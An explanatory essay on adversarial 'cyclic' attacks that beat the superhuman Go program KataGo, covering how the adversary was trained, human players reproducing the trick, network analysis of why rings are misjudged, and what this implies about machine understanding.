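# Adversarial exploits of superhuman Go programs as evidence against machine understanding

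## Go, KataGo and the question of machine understanding

Adversarial exploits are ways to beat a program at the board game Go by using one specific weakness, without playing well. The best-known ones work against KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu released in 2019 and that plays far above the level of any human professional. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a computer opponent that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games at strong settings but lost to human amateurs. It won by luring KataGo into building a ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. Human players have since learned to do the same.

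The mistake is so elementary that it bears on the old question in the philosophy of mind of whether a machine that does something better than people do also understands what it is doing. Judging that takes some knowledge of the game and how the program plays it.

### The rules that matter

People in China were playing Go more than 2,500 years ago. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones of their colour on the 361 intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move once placed, but the opponent can capture and remove them. A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the scoring rules best suited to computer play, each side then counts the points its stones occupy or surround. White adds points for moving second, usually 6.5 or 7.5, and the higher total wins.

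The exploits depend on Go's capture rule. Stones of the same colour belong to one group if they are connected along the lines of the board, either directly or through other stones of that colour. Diagonal contact does not connect stones. A group's liberties are the empty points next to it along the lines. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board, whatever its size.

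A single black stone in the middle of an empty area has four liberties, the points above, below, left and right of it. If Black adds a second stone directly to its right, the two form one group with six liberties, two above, two below and one at each end. White needs six moves to capture the pair if Black does nothing. After five of them the group has one liberty left and is in "atari", meaning that the opponent can capture it on the next move. If the last liberty is the point at the right-hand end and it is Black's turn, Black can play there, which makes a group of three stones with three liberties, the points above, below and to the right of the new stone. If it is White's turn, White plays there and captures both stones.

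Liberties are counted the same way for every shape. Eight black stones around a single empty point form a closed ring with thirteen liberties, twelve outside and one inside. A group whose stones form a closed ring is called a cyclic group. A larger ring can have white stones inside it, and White can then fill the ring's liberties from both inside and outside.

An empty point that a group encloses is an "eye". While the ring of eight still has liberties outside, a white stone in its centre would have no liberties and capture nothing, so the move is useless and most rule sets forbid it. Once White has filled all twelve outside points, the centre is the ring's last liberty, and a white stone there captures the ring because the opponent's stones are removed before the player's own. One eye therefore only delays capture. A group with two separate eyes is safe, or "alive", because White would have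 to fill both at the same time and can place only one stone per turn. A group that cannot make two eyes, or connect to a group that has them, is normally "dead", and both sides often leave it on the board until the end of the game.

In a capturing race, two neighbouring groups of opposite colours both lack two eyes, and each can survive only by capturing the other. Players can settle simple cases by counting liberties. If each group has four, whoever moves first wins, but a group with five beats a group with four even if its owner moves second.

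When players differ in strength, the weaker one usually takes Black and places several handicap stones on the board before White's first move. A nine-stone handicap is a very large advantage.

### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes the design, which broadly follows DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero but needs far less computing power to train.

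The network's input is a stack of 18 yes-or-no maps of the board, each with an entry for every point. Some maps mark the stones of each side and others the last five moves. Three mark the stones that have one, two or three liberties, so the network does not have to compute whether a group is in atari. The maps then pass through many layers, most of them convolutional, meaning that each layer computes new values for a point from the values at that point and its immediate neighbours. Information about one end of a long group therefore needs several layers to reach the other end. A few layers also feed in averages and maxima over the whole board, which gives every point some global context at once.

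Two outputs matter for play. The policy network gives each possible move a probability, with higher probabilities for moves that are likely to be good. The value network estimates the chance of winning from the current position. The two are often named separately, but they are "heads" on one shared network. Further outputs predict the final score and which player will own each point at the end. Wu added these because a win or loss alone gives little information about which part of the board the network misjudged.

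The program could simply play the policy network's favourite move. Normally it searches first, in a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. Starting from the current position, the program follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that it has not yet examined. It adds that position to its tree, runs the network on it, and uses the value estimate to update the average for every move along the way. One such descent is a playout. At each step down, the program picks the move $c$ with the highest value of

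$$V(c) + 1.1 \, P(c) \, \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(c)}$$

Here $V(c)$ is the average value of the positions examined so far after move $c$, $P(c)$ is the probability the policy network assigns to $c$, $N(c)$ is the number of playouts that have gone through $c$, and $N$ is the total for all candidate moves. The first term favours moves that have led to high-value positions, and the second favours moves with a high policy probability and few playouts so far.

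As an invented example of this balance, suppose 100 playouts have passed through a position. Move A has had 80 of them, with $V = 0.10$ and $P = 0.6$, and scores about 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.18. Move B has had four, with $V = 0.05$ and $P = 0.1$, and scores 0.05 + 0.22 = 0.27. The next playout goes to B, although A looks better so far. If the search has never tried a move and the policy network gives it a probability of 0.001, its second term is about 0.01, and a hundred times as many playouts would raise that only to 0.11. So search corrects the policy network most easily among moves to which the network already gives a reasonable probability. Search also depends on the value network at every new position. If the value network misjudges a whole family of positions, averaging over many of them does not remove the error, and the search has to run deep enough to reach positions outside the family.

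The program's search budget is the number of visits, or positions it examines per move (the papers use "visits" and "playouts" almost interchangeably). A budget of one visit means no search. When the budget runs out, the program usually plays the move that received the most visits.

Both parts of the network learn from games that KataGo plays against itself, known as self-play. Training starts from random moves and uses no human games. In each game, a search guided by the current network picks the moves for both sides. Training then shifts the policy network's probabilities towards the way the search distributed its playouts, and the value network's estimates towards the actual result of the game. Search tends to find better moves than the policy network alone, so the policy network has a slightly better player to imitate. The improved network then makes the next round of search stronger.

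Wu's main run took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games. Volunteers later contributed computing power to a much longer run, and the version that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained on about 57 million games. KataGo played both sides in these games, so the network learned mostly from the kinds of position that arise when it plays itself.

### What "superhuman" rests on

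The evidence that KataGo is superhuman comes largely from comparisons with other programs. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, won all 20 of its games against four professionals then ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world. Wu later tested the original KataGo against ELF's final network. KataGo won 239 of 400 games when both used 1,600 playouts per move, and 246 and 254 of 400 in two matches with equal thinking time. Later KataGo networks are much stronger.

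Wang and colleagues use Elo ratings to compare such results with human play. A lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to about ten wins for every loss. They assume that the ELF version that beat the professionals, which examined 80,000 positions per move, would win at least nine games in ten against the best human. They concede that its 20 straight wins don't quite establish this, since those wins alone support a win rate of only about 83% or more. The assumption puts that ELF version at 4,245 or more, against 3,845 for the top human. They then use games between programs to rate weaker ones. The strongest KataGo network of 2022, playing without search, won 27 of 3,200 games against the original KataGo with 1,600 visits, and after the remaining adjustments they rate it at about 2,738.

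Without search, the network plays at the level of a weak professional, which is remarkable for a program that looks no moves ahead. The paper's main text describes it as stronger, competitive with top professionals. The appendix is the better guide because it contains the calculation, and rankings from an online Go server support its lower estimate. A slightly older network without search ranked among the top 100 European players on that server.

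KataGo needs only a little search to become superhuman. Wang and colleagues put the threshold at around 128 playouts per move. For newer networks, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) find in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that 64 visits are enough.

| Player | Estimated Elo rating | Source |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 network, no search | 2,738 | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022 network, 8 playouts | 3,063 | Wang and colleagues |
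| Top human in 2022 | 3,845 | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022 network, 512 playouts | 4,500 | Wang and colleagues |
| Highest human rating on record, May 2024 | 3,877 | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 network, 64 visits | 3,951 | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024 network, 64 visits | 3,967 | Tseng and colleagues |

The estimates of KataGo's strength all depend on strength being transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by a predictable margin. The exploits break this assumption, since the opponent that beats KataGo loses to amateurs. "Superhuman" therefore has to mean reliably stronger than the best professionals in ordinary play. That claim looks safe, because KataGo's estimated lead at 512 playouts is more than 600 Elo points, which leaves room for considerable error in the chain of comparisons.

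### The puzzle and two inferences

Professionals learn from KataGo by playing against it and using it to analyse games. Yet a Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team, who had studied the games their adversarial program won, beat a KataGo bot even after giving it nine handicap stones. A human professional with that head start would almost never lose to anyone, human or machine. Tseng and colleagues add that an ordinary amateur can save the huge ring-shaped groups that KataGo loses virtually every time, usually by capturing the enemy stones inside the ring before the ring itself is captured.

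Tseng and colleagues conclude that Go programs "fail to represent a feature", the cyclic shape, that amateurs easily learn. That is a claim about what the network represents. Getting from there to a claim about understanding takes more steps, and one of them concerns concepts. A player has the concept of a group, in the sense that matters here, if the player can recognise groups, draw the right consequences (this one is about to die, that one is safe), and do both in unfamiliar cases. With that in hand, the inference from the exploits to a lack of understanding goes as follows:

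1. Under the cyclic attack, KataGo loses large groups that an ordinary amateur would save.
2. A player who had the concept of a group would not lose them.
3. So KataGo lacks the concept of a group.
4. Nobody who lacks that concept understands Go.
5. So KataGo does not understand Go.

The opening premise is about what happened in games. The claim that a player with the concept would not lose the groups is about causes, since a player might have the concept and still lose them for some other reason. Experiments on the network can test this claim. The claim that understanding Go requires the concept depends on what understanding is. Understanding a subject is roughly grasping how its parts depend on one another, but philosophers disagree about how much grasp is enough and whether isolated gaps count against understanding.

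The other inference concerns creativity. Go programs have played moves that professionals had not considered and then took up themselves, and it is natural to ask whether the programs deserve credit for insight. The argument that they do not starts from the conclusion just reached:

1. KataGo does not understand Go.
2. An original insight is a new and valuable idea that someone reaches through some grasp of why it works.
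3. Without an understanding of Go, KataGo has no grasp of why its new moves work.
4. So KataGo's new moves, however strong, are not original insights.

A person can accept the conclusion of one argument and reject the other's. Someone might agree that KataGo does not understand Go as a whole but reject the third step, holding that it grasps enough about the opening, for example, to have an insight there. Someone else might think that KataGo understands Go well apart from one blind spot but still deny it insight, because it found its new moves through trial and error over millions of games.

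## How a weak player can beat a superhuman program

An exploit lets a weaker player beat KataGo. A win by a stronger player does not necessarily reveal a flaw. For example, a copy of KataGo trained for several more years, or allowed to examine a hundred times as many positions per move, would usually beat the original, but those wins would not be evidence of a gap in the original's understanding of the game.

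Wang and colleagues distinguish an exploit from stronger play by looking for a loop in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats a third player, and the third player beats the attacker. Game theorists call such a loop, like the one in rock, paper, scissors, non-transitive. An attacker that was simply better at Go would beat the third player too. KataGo beats professionals, but amateurs, including a novice on the research team, beat the attacker. The team also measures how much computing power the attacker needs, since one that needed more than KataGo did might just be a better Go program.

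Game theory puts a number on this kind of weakness. A player's exploitability is the amount by which the best possible opponent does better against that player than it would against perfect play:

$$\text{exploitability}(v) = \max_{a} u(a, v) - u^*$$

Here $u(a, v)$ is the average result of attacker $a$ against player $v$, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $u^*$ is the average result against perfect play. Under perfect play one colour always wins, so $u^*$ is 0.5 if the two sides take each colour equally often. If an attacker wins 97% of its games, its opponent's exploitability is therefore at least 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5. Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, too many for anyone to compute a player's exact exploitability or to play perfectly, so every Go player has some weakness.

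There was reason to expect KataGo's weaknesses to be small or very hard to find. In idealised versions of self-play, players converge on a strategy that nobody can exploit, because any weakness loses them games until training removes it. Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) had also argued, in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, that loops in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A become rarer in games like Go as players get stronger.

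### Training against a frozen opponent

KataGo learned by playing itself. Wang and colleagues instead trained a new network, the adversary, on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, the victim, which could not learn from its losses. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player. Unlike an ordinary opponent, it could also run KataGo's network on any position and read the outputs, though it could not see the network's internal weights. Anyone who downloads the program can do the same. KataGo's developer later retrained it on ring positions, but Tseng and colleagues still found rings that beat it.

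The adversary's search also differs from an ordinary one, which looks for the opponent's best reply. It instead draws KataGo's reply at random from KataGo's own policy probabilities. Suppose one of KataGo's groups is in danger, and KataGo's policy network gives 1% to the move that saves it and 70% to a large but irrelevant move elsewhere. Given enough playouts, an ordinary search finds the saving move and rates the trap as a failure. In the adversary's search, about 70 of every 100 playouts that reach the position continue with the blunder and one with the rescue, so the trap is rated highly.

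On its own turns, the adversary chooses moves with the same kind of formula as KataGo, balancing value against policy probability. The averages and playout counts exclude positions where KataGo is to move, unless the game has ended there. This version of the search assumes that KataGo plays its policy network's moves without looking ahead, so it underestimates a KataGo that searches. A second version runs KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns. This models KataGo accurately but multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses, which makes it impractical when KataGo searches deeply.

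The adversary's network has 6 blocks of layers to KataGo's 40 and uses about a fiftieth of the arithmetic to evaluate a position. It starts from random weights and trains only on positions where it is the adversary's turn, since training on KataGo's moves would teach it to imitate KataGo. A random network loses almost every game to a strong one, so it has little to learn from. The extra outputs that Wu added to KataGo's design, such as the prediction of who will own each point, help because they carry information even in a lost game.

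KataGo's developers publish the networks from every stage of its training, so the adversary could train on a curriculum, starting against a very weak network and moving to a stronger one each time it won more than half its games. The curriculum for the cyclic attack had 28 stages. The first eleven went from an early network to the strongest one, all without search. The other 17 kept the strongest network and raised its search from 2 to 131,072 visits per move. For most of those stages, the adversary had to win 75% of its games to advance.

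Wang and colleagues estimate that training the adversary took 2,223 days of work for one V100, a data-centre graphics processor, against at least 15,881 such days for KataGo. That is 14.0% of KataGo's computing power, and probably less, since the KataGo figure is a minimum. The adversary played about a million games, under 2% of KataGo's total. Its share of the computing is larger because games late in training, against a victim that searches deeply, take more computing to generate. With 7.6% of KataGo's computing power, the adversary already won 94% of its games against a KataGo with 4,096 visits.

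### The passing trick and the dispute over scoring

The team's first adversary did not use rings. Its training took 20.4 processor-days, or 0.13% of the processor time used to train KataGo, and it won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest KataGo network playing without search. It secured one corner of the board, let KataGo surround everything else, and scattered weak stones through KataGo's area. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, which ended the game with the adversary ahead on points.

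The adversary won because of how the computer counted. The games used Tromp-Taylor rules, a standard for computer Go, in which any stone still on the board counts as alive. The version used here makes one exception: it removes stones trapped inside groups that the opponent could never capture, even if the groups' owner passed for the rest of the game. KataGo's groups were not that secure, so the adversary's stray stones stayed on the board and KataGo got no points for the empty area around them. In a sample of 250 games, after KataGo's last move, its value network gave it more than a 99.5% chance of winning and its score output predicted a win by 134.5 points on average. One move later, it lost by about 86 points.

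Human players instead agree on which stones are dead, remove them and then count, and if they disagree they play on. By that standard KataGo had won, and passing was the natural thing to do. The objection is that the adversary won on a scoring technicality.

Wang and colleagues answer that KataGo lost under the rules it was playing by. The network receives the rule settings as input, and Wu estimated that between a few per cent and 20% of its training games used similar rules. The team had switched off optional settings that encourage KataGo to pass as a human would.

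That answer refutes the charge of unfair rules, but the passing trick is still weak evidence about KataGo's knowledge of the game itself. *Pass attack*, a page by FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the team worked, acknowledges that KataGo's high estimate is right "in a way", since capturing most of the stray stones would be simple. The error also disappears with a little look-ahead. The adversary won 87.8% of games against 8 visits if it modelled KataGo's search exactly, but only 8% against 16 visits, and it could not win against 32. A much cruder opponent, a script that played random moves around the outer edge of the board, won 45% of its games when KataGo had Black and did not search, but it stopped working once KataGo had 4 visits.

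The team's better defense was to change KataGo's code so that it could pass only when it had no legal move left outside territory that was permanently its own. The passing adversary then lost all 1,000 games. The change hardly weakened KataGo in normal play, as the modified program won 461 of 1,000 games against the original when both used 2,048 visits. But it did create one new flaw, because in some standoffs the player who moves first loses stones, so the right move is to pass. When the team trained a second adversary in the same way against the modified program, they therefore also had to test it against the original. This was the adversary that discovered the ring attack.

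### A cyclic game, move by move

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, annotated a typical game in which the adversary played White and KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move.

By move 9 the adversary had already made poor moves, and KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90%. A strong human playing Black would also have had a large advantage.

At move 20 the adversary began building a small square of four stones in one quarter of the board. By normal judgement those stones were dead. Elsewhere it played mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, which left the whole centre to Black. Pelrine suspects this helped the adversary later, since a player who is strong in an area can safely ignore many of the opponent's moves there.

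At move 74 the adversary started to use its "dead" stones. Over more than a hundred moves it slowly surrounded the black stones in the upper left, which came to form a ring with white stones both inside and outside it.

Positions like this are capturing races, which a player can lose by waiting too long. In an invented example, the black ring has eight liberties, the white stones inside it have five, and the two groups share none. Black can safely play elsewhere three times while White fills the ring's liberties, because both groups then have five liberties and it is Black's move. If Black plays elsewhere a fourth time, the ring has four liberties left and Black still needs five moves to capture the stones inside, so White captures the ring first.

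Move 189 was Black's last chance. Several straightforward moves would have saved the ring and won the game by a huge margin, and Pelrine thinks that even someone who had played for a few months might have found one. KataGo played a different move, and after that the ring could not escape. The game went on for another 109 moves and, according to FAR AI's *Game analysis*, White won by 83.5 points.

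In games like this, KataGo's estimate of its own chances usually stays above 99% until just before the capture, often until one move before. Sometimes it swings instead. In another game that FAR AI analyse, with 4,096 visits, the estimate was 91% at move 248, less than 1% at move 250 and more than 99% at move 254. It fell below 1% again at move 266, was back at 99% two moves later, and dropped for good at move 272, one move before the adversary captured the group. Wu attributes the misjudgment to the network counting the same liberties more than once as it adds them up around the ring.

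### How often it works, and what search does about it

Wang and colleagues report the matches below for KataGo with and without the passing ban. The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of them.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version of KataGo | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | passing ban | 1,048 | 100% |
| 1 (no search) | original | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | passing ban | 1,052 | 95.7% |
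| 4,096 | original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | original | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | original | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits and above, the program in the table is far stronger than any human. At ten million visits, a single move takes over an hour on a high-end home computer. The last two figures are rough. A 72% win rate over 50 games is compatible with a true rate of about 58% to 84%. KataGo also ran many searches in parallel to finish these games in reasonable time, which makes it slightly weaker at a given number of visits.

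The adversary either captures the ring or loses heavily. In the ten sample games that FAR AI's *Cyclic attack* lists at 4,096 visits, it won eight by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost two by 155.5 and 231.5. Pelrine also looked at ten games that the adversary lost. In all ten it had set up a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four of them it could have captured the ring on that move or the next but failed to, which is consistent with it being a poor Go player. In the other six KataGo escaped, though mostly through moves it might have played anyway to finish a won game.

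The adversary's results on different board sizes support the idea that its wins depend on the ring. The team tested it on boards from 7 by 7 upwards, and it won only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger, the same sizes on which it builds rings.

The adversary beats KataGo without looking further ahead than it does. The adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits, and more search didn't help and may have hurt. A better model of KataGo does help. The adversary lost nine of the 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, and Pelrine judged that it had reached a winning position in five of those nine. When the team reran the five positions with the search that simulates KataGo's own look-ahead, the adversary found the winning move every time, in some cases after simulating only ten of KataGo's visits, so its win rate could exceed the 82% in the table.

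Search gives KataGo some protection. Pelrine picked ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of the ten. As its training opponents searched more deeply, the adversary adapted by laying traps that took longer to close. KataGo's decisive mistake came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture at 1,600 visits and 8.4 moves before it at ten million, in samples of 25 games each. The team also took five positions from games KataGo had lost at a million visits and gave it a billion visits on each. It chose a losing move in all five. The longer the trap, the further KataGo has to read before its search gets past the positions that its network misjudges.

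### Other programs and other attacks

Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are independent programs built with the same general method as KataGo. Wang and colleagues tested their adversary against both without training it further, at settings that made each program stronger than a superhuman KataGo with 128 visits. The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF (3.5%).

Those rates are high for a player of the adversary's strength, who would ordinarily win no games, and the adversary achieved them while still predicting KataGo's moves instead of its actual opponent's. One of the attack's authors commented under the online essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that somebody who won 3.5% of games against the top-ranked human would have a rating of about 3,245, inside the world's top 250. He added that the adversary won all of its games with the ring. The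 cause is therefore unlikely to be an accident of KataGo's training. Wu commented on the same essay that he had tried ring positions by hand on Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, and that all three misjudged them badly.

Two other groups attacked strong Go programs at about the same time. One was Timbers and colleagues (2022), who, according to Wang and colleagues, used a very similar method in *Approximate Exploitability* on a private copy of AlphaZero, with a search that draws on the opponent's policy and a curriculum of growing search budgets. Their attacker won 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits. The significance of these results depends on the copy's strength, and nobody outside had played it. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength through three chains of comparison, which put it anywhere between the world's top 300 and slightly better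 than the best humans. The ring attack is stronger evidence that superhuman programs can be exploited, since it beat a program whose superiority to humans is beyond serious doubt.

Lan and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, added two moves to existing positions and looked for cases in which the additions made KataGo play badly, although KataGo with 800 visits estimated that they barely changed its chances of winning. They found such cases for KataGo with fewer than 50 visits. Wang and colleagues object that the set-up is unrealistic, because KataGo's network takes recent moves as input, so the altered record implied that KataGo had just chosen a poor move, and an attacker who could dictate an opponent's moves would have easier ways to win. This is a fair objection to the result as an attack. The result is still some evidence of how the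 network evaluates positions, but with so little search KataGo is a much weaker player than the version that loses to rings.

### Humans carry out the attack

Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then played the attack himself, with no computer help during the games. The Financial Times broke the story in February 2023, describing him as an American one level below the top amateur ranking. FAR AI gives his rank as 6 dan, and the top amateur rank is 7 dan. Headlines elsewhere called him an amateur, which is accurate but misleading. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* compares his rank to that of an international master in chess, who is much stronger than a club player but weaker than a leading professional. Pelrine would lose to KataGo in ordinary play, as professionals do.

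Pelrine's main test was on KGS, an online Go server, against JBXKata005, the strongest bot available there at the time. The bot ran a custom version of KataGo and had no connection to the research team. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. In the one he lost, he captured the ring as planned, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win, according to FAR AI's *Human games*. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move, and won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero when it used 4,096.

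In the game against KataGo, Pelrine played White and by move 36 had a group in place for Black to surround. By move 95 he had arranged the board so that filling the last gap in the ring was Black's best move, so forming the ring was not a mistake. By move 122 he had surrounded the ring. He then had to fill its liberties before KataGo defended, while holding enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. KataGo resigned at move 210.

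Pelrine then gave JBXKata005, a version of KataGo, a head start of three, five and finally nine stones, and won each time. In the nine-stone game his encirclement was full of holes at move 141, and the bot could easily have made its group safe or captured some of the stones around it. It did neither and resigned at move 227. By comparison, beating KataGo is remarkable even for Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, with a two-stone handicap in his favor. Lantz's *go lives* describes three such games from 2026, in which Shin lost the first and won the other two. The Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed called the margin of the last win "absolutely absurd".

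Other players have since used rings to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and the Chinese program FineArt, according to Wang and colleagues. How strong a person has to be is less clear. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* called the weakness a blind spot that "even intermediate players could exploit", while *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* says its readers probably can't exploit it themselves. In the method that essay describes, the player builds a small group inside the opponent's area, lets the opponent surround it, loosely surrounds the surrounding stones, and starts filling their liberties even if the race looks hopeless. The method requires good basic skills, and Pelrine's results can't show how far down the ranks it works.

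Some readers doubted that the wins were Pelrine's. A commenter on the essay objected that a KataGo-style training run had found the strategy, using several per cent of KataGo's own computing power, and that a human had only carried it out. Someone replied that this was like preparing for a chess match. A player who uses a computer to find a refutation of an opponent's favourite opening still wins the game. Since nobody can memorise every line, the computer has to supply something general that the player can apply to positions it never covered. The same person accepted that if a computer found two odd opening moves after which Magnus Carlsen had a stroke and played at random, whoever made those moves would deserve no credit for beating him. Pelrine does deserve credit, because in every game he had to build a new ring against an opponent that was otherwise outplaying him, and keep enough of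 the board for the ring to decide the game.

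## Does KataGo have the concept of a group?

The ring attack works because KataGo evaluates a doomed group as safe. That alone doesn't show that the program lacks the concept of a group, since a beginner who knows what a group is can still lose one by miscounting its liberties. The answer depends on whether KataGo's mistakes follow the pattern we would expect from someone who has the concept but sometimes slips.

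### What having the concept takes

Having the concept of a group means recognising groups and drawing the right conclusions about them, in unfamiliar cases as well as familiar ones. If familiar cases sufficed, a large enough store of remembered shapes would count as having the concept, and KataGo could have built such a store over its tens of millions of self-play games.

The philosopher Gareth Evans gave a version of the requirement, the generality constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). If someone can think that *a* is F, and has a notion of what it is to be G, they must be able to think that *a* is G. So someone who can think that a straight chain has four liberties, and who can think about rings, must be able to think that a ring has four liberties. A player who could apply "has four liberties" only to straight chains would lack the general concept and have only a trick for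 straight chains.

Evans's constraint concerns which thoughts a person can have, not whether they are true, so a player who counts eight liberties on a ring that has four easily meets it. KataGo may meet it too, in whatever sense a network has thoughts, since it evaluates a ring as readily as any other group. The demand that the consequences be right in unfamiliar cases is harder to meet. Everybody gets some of those cases wrong, so it can't require zero errors. A fair reading is that the errors should be occasional slips that a second look tends to fix. If someone always misjudges the same kind of shape in the same direction, the fault probably lies in how that person counts.

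KataGo's failure has at least three possible explanations, and each leads to different predictions. The first is that KataGo has no concept of a group, only a vast stock of patterns that tend to go with good moves. It should then misjudge many groups that have nothing to do with rings. The second is that it has a local substitute for the concept, a procedure that gives the right answer for nearly every shape in self-play but the wrong answer for rings. Its errors should then appear when there is a ring and disappear when there isn't, whatever else is on the board. The third is that KataGo has a sound concept of a group but misapplies it because the position is so unlike anything in its training. Other strange positions should then cause similar errors, and more time to search should usually fix them.

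KataGo's ordinary play makes it hard to believe that the program has nothing like the concept of a group. Fights over groups decide many games, and a program that couldn't tell safe groups from doomed ones would not beat professionals. It takes experiments to determine whether KataGo uses a substitute for the concept or has the concept and misapplies it.

### Breaking the ring

To isolate the effect of the ring from everything else about a strange position, Wang and colleagues used minimal pairs, which are pairs of boards that differ by only one or two stones. They composed one pair by hand, with few moves left to play. Swapping the colours of two adjacent stones opens the ring but leaves the score, the safety of every group, every liberty count and the best next moves unchanged. Another pair comes from a game one of the team played against KataGo. Changing the colour of one stone opens the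 ring and shifts the score by at most one point, too little to change the winner.

In both pairs the ring is dead and its owner has lost, whether the ring is closed or open. Yet without search, many versions of KataGo evaluate the closed and open positions very differently. Wang and colleagues call the difference dramatic but give no figures.

Wu had seen the same thing when he edited positions himself. In a comment under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, he described three versions of a surrounded group. In one, the surrounding stones link into a ring, and KataGo misjudges the ring. In the other two, the surrounding stones still enclose the inner group but don't link into a ring, and KataGo's evaluation is fine. It made no difference whether the surrounding stones had most of their liberties on the outside or shared them with the group inside.

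This counts against the idea that KataGo has a sound concept of a group and fails only in unusual positions. KataGo handles the opened ring, though that board is about as unusual as the same board with the ring closed. One could still argue that the ring itself is the unusual feature, but that is hard to distinguish from KataGo using a substitute for the concept that fails on rings. The evidence is limited, because Wang and colleagues analysed only a handful of positions, all chosen by hand, and Wu's report that the effect holds "across many positions" is a developer's summary, not a controlled test.

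The pairs also count against the explanation that KataGo can't detect rings, because closing the ring changes its estimate when it shouldn't. If the network couldn't distinguish a closed ring from an open one, it would give both boards the same evaluation, and the correct one, since it evaluates the open board correctly. An amateur gets the closed ring right without needing to notice that it is a ring, because the liberties are the same either way.

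### Inside the network

A network's activations are the numbers it computes on the way from the board to its outputs. In the 40-block KataGo network that the attack beat, each layer has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. Wang and colleagues ran the network on both boards of a pair and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The two sets are fairly similar at layer 25, but at layer 26 a few channels differ strongly, and two of them, which they label M4 and K15, differ across the entire board. These two channels stand out in both the hand-made pair and the pair from the real game.

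They then tried a pair of positions, adapted from one of the adversary's games, in which the ring is safe. Moving one stone by one point leaves the ring open, but the group is alive either way and KataGo is winning. Channels M4 and K15 still differed between the two positions, but more faintly. As a control, they took a position where the ring is already open and changed only the latest move, which affects neither the ring nor the state of the game. Neither channel did anything unusual, so they don't simply react to any moved stone.

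Retraining on ring positions affects the same channels. On the real-game ring, M4 and K15 differ between the attacked network and a retrained one much as they do when a stone opens the ring. Wang and colleagues also compared nine successive versions of the network. Retraining made little difference before about layer 11 but a pronounced one from about layer 21, which suggests the misjudgement happens fairly late in the computation.

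It is less clear what M4 and K15 represent. They might represent the ring itself, or a judgement such as "the big group is safe" or "this side is winning", which flips when the ring closes. The difference covers the whole board, which fits a judgement well. So does the fainter difference for the living ring, where the judgement should be almost the same on both boards. Wang and colleagues suggest that this difference is fainter because the group is alive regardless of "the illusion created by the cycle". They also warn that layer 26 may only be where the error shows most strongly, since the networks diverge in earlier layers.

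Tseng and colleagues say that Go programs "fail to represent" cyclic shapes. Something in the network plainly does respond to rings, so the phrase is better read as a claim about how the network uses that response. To represent rings in the sense that matters for a concept, the network would need a response that occurs for rings of every size and place and leads to the right conclusion about their safety. Tseng and colleagues' evidence is of this kind, since they found that what KataGo learned from one variety of ring did not carry over smoothly to others, although humans find the varieties about equally easy to handle.

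### Counting the same liberties again

Wu's explanation is that the network counts a ring's liberties more than once. He starts from the fact that convolutional layers pass information only between neighbouring points, which he compares to a game of telephone. The network can count a long group's liberties by passing running totals along the stones. In his example, a stone receives a count of three liberties from its eastern neighbour, adds the liberty directly above itself, and passes a total of four to its western neighbour.

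On a chain with two ends this gives the right answer. Number the stones in order, let $\ell_i$ be the liberties that stone $i$ contributes, and let $m_i^{(t)}$ be the total it passes on after $t$ steps, starting from zero:

$$m_i^{(t)} = \ell_i + m_{i-1}^{(t-1)}$$

No stone passes a total to the first stone in the chain, so the total at the last stone settles at $\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_n$. On a ring of $n$ stones, stone $n$ passes its total back to stone 1, so the total keeps growing, and after $k$ full laps every stone holds $k$ times the true number of liberties.

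In a hypothetical ring of 16 stones around a three-by-three area, with 3 liberties left, the running total is 3 after 16 steps, which is correct, but 6 after 32 steps and 9 after 48. A 40-block network with two convolutions per block has about 80 steps available, enough for five laps and a total of 15. A count that marked each stone and empty point it visited would stop at 3 after one lap, because every point would already be marked.

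Programmers know this mistake from algorithms that walk through a network of connections without recording where they have been. Such an algorithm works if the connections branch like a tree but goes wrong if they loop. Recording takes extra memory, because a message has to carry information about which liberties it already includes, whereas a running total is a single number. The extra memory would also have brought almost no benefit in training. Wu estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, and in top professional play a notable case comes up only every few years. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are very common, but a few layers can take in the whole shape at once, so the network can learn them separately.

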